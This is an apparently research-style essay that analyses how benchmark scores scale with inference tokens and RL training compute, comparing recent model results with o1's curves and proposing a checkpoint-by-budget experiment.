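The gain on Terminal-Bench is modest in points, as McFadyen and colleagues describe it, but the slope is steeper than on Humanity's Last Exam. The budget grew by a factor of only 1.4 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 78 on Humanity's Last Exam. The Terminal-Bench slope is uncertain, though, because the researchers estimated the typical budget from a time limit. The FrontierMath gain varied widely between models (±11 points) and comes from only 12 problems.

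All of these slopes are far below the 30 points per OOM in o1's inference panel. The ceiling doesn't explain the gap, because the models finished at about 42% on Humanity's Last Exam and 63% on FrontierMath on average. In log-odds, the slopes are about 0.27 and 0.48 per OOM, compared with 1.39 for o1 on the AIME. Some of the difference comes from measuring beyond the budgets where models improve fastest, and some from counting the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Even so, the inference half of Ord's ratio clearly depends on the test, and a 100x increase in inference can raise scores much less than it did for o1.

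A curve counted as levelled off if the last doubling of the budget raised the score at a rate below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, calculated as the gain divided by log₁₀ 2. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench, and so were all ten on the 71 short cybersecurity challenges. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the typical budget.

The threshold for continued growth is low for tests of this size. On Terminal-Bench, one model's curve in one version of the experiment is based on 430 attempts, so two extra successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5 points per order of magnitude.

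A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, measured by how many of 32 steps the model completed, the scores of both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off. The researchers think the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

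How a model uses its tokens matters as much as how many it uses. Splitting the token budget for Humanity's Last Exam into ten attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right, raised the average score from 42% to 61%. The same change raised the average FrontierMath score by less than 3 points, and three of the six models did worse there with ten short attempts than with one long one. Like coverage in *Large Language Monkeys*, the 61% is an upper limit, because a user would still have to pick out the right attempt. The study's own curves have the same weakness, because they credit an attempt if any of its submissions was correct.

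The comparison of model generations bears on whether RL saves tokens or extends what a model can do. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks and solved them more consistently on five. On four benchmarks, they also used significantly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Counting only the tokens saved at equal scores, as the comparison of o1 with o3 does, would miss much of the progress between these models. Like the o1 and o3 charts, these results don't isolate the effect of RL.

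### Where an inference slope may change

At long budgets, an inference curve may have a different slope once compute per task exceeds the largest amount the model used in RL training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates gains up to that amount from gains beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation. He thinks compute extrapolation is a more recent development that AI companies are still learning to master.

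The context window may produce another bend. Ord guesses that the slope becomes slightly shallower once a model's reasoning exceeds its window (1 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and the software starts to summarise earlier parts. He notes that the usual scaling curves stop before that point. McFadyen and colleagues used budgets well past it, but didn't compare the slopes on either side.

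### RL and inference curves for the same model

The o1 panels appear to be the only public pair of RL and inference curves for the same model on the same test, and that test, the AIME, no longer separates the leading models. McFadyen and colleagues report inference curves but no figures for RL compute. The ScaleRL study has detailed RL curves but covers only two limits on answer length. The Qwen3 study includes many sampled answers from a trained model but no plot of accuracy against answer length.

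A group with an open model could fill this gap at moderate cost, because the expensive part is the RL run, and researchers already save checkpoints during such runs. They would test three checkpoints, each with ten times the RL compute of the one before, at three token budgets on the same questions. If RL adds 0.7 to the log-odds per OOM and inference adds 1.4, as in the invented case earlier, and the lowest setting scores 20%, the results would be:

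| RL compute | 1x tokens | 3.2x tokens | 10x tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 10x | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 100x | 50% | 67% | 80% |

With 500 questions, each score near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, equivalent to the gain from using 1.2 times the tokens or 1.3 times the RL compute. Scores are equal along the diagonals because, at Ord's exchange rate, ten times the RL compute gives the same score as 3.2 times the tokens. If RL mainly teaches a model to use longer answers, as Ord believes, scores would rise more steeply in the right-hand column than in the left-hand one. No single exchange rate would then describe the model, and the researchers would have to report one for each answer length.
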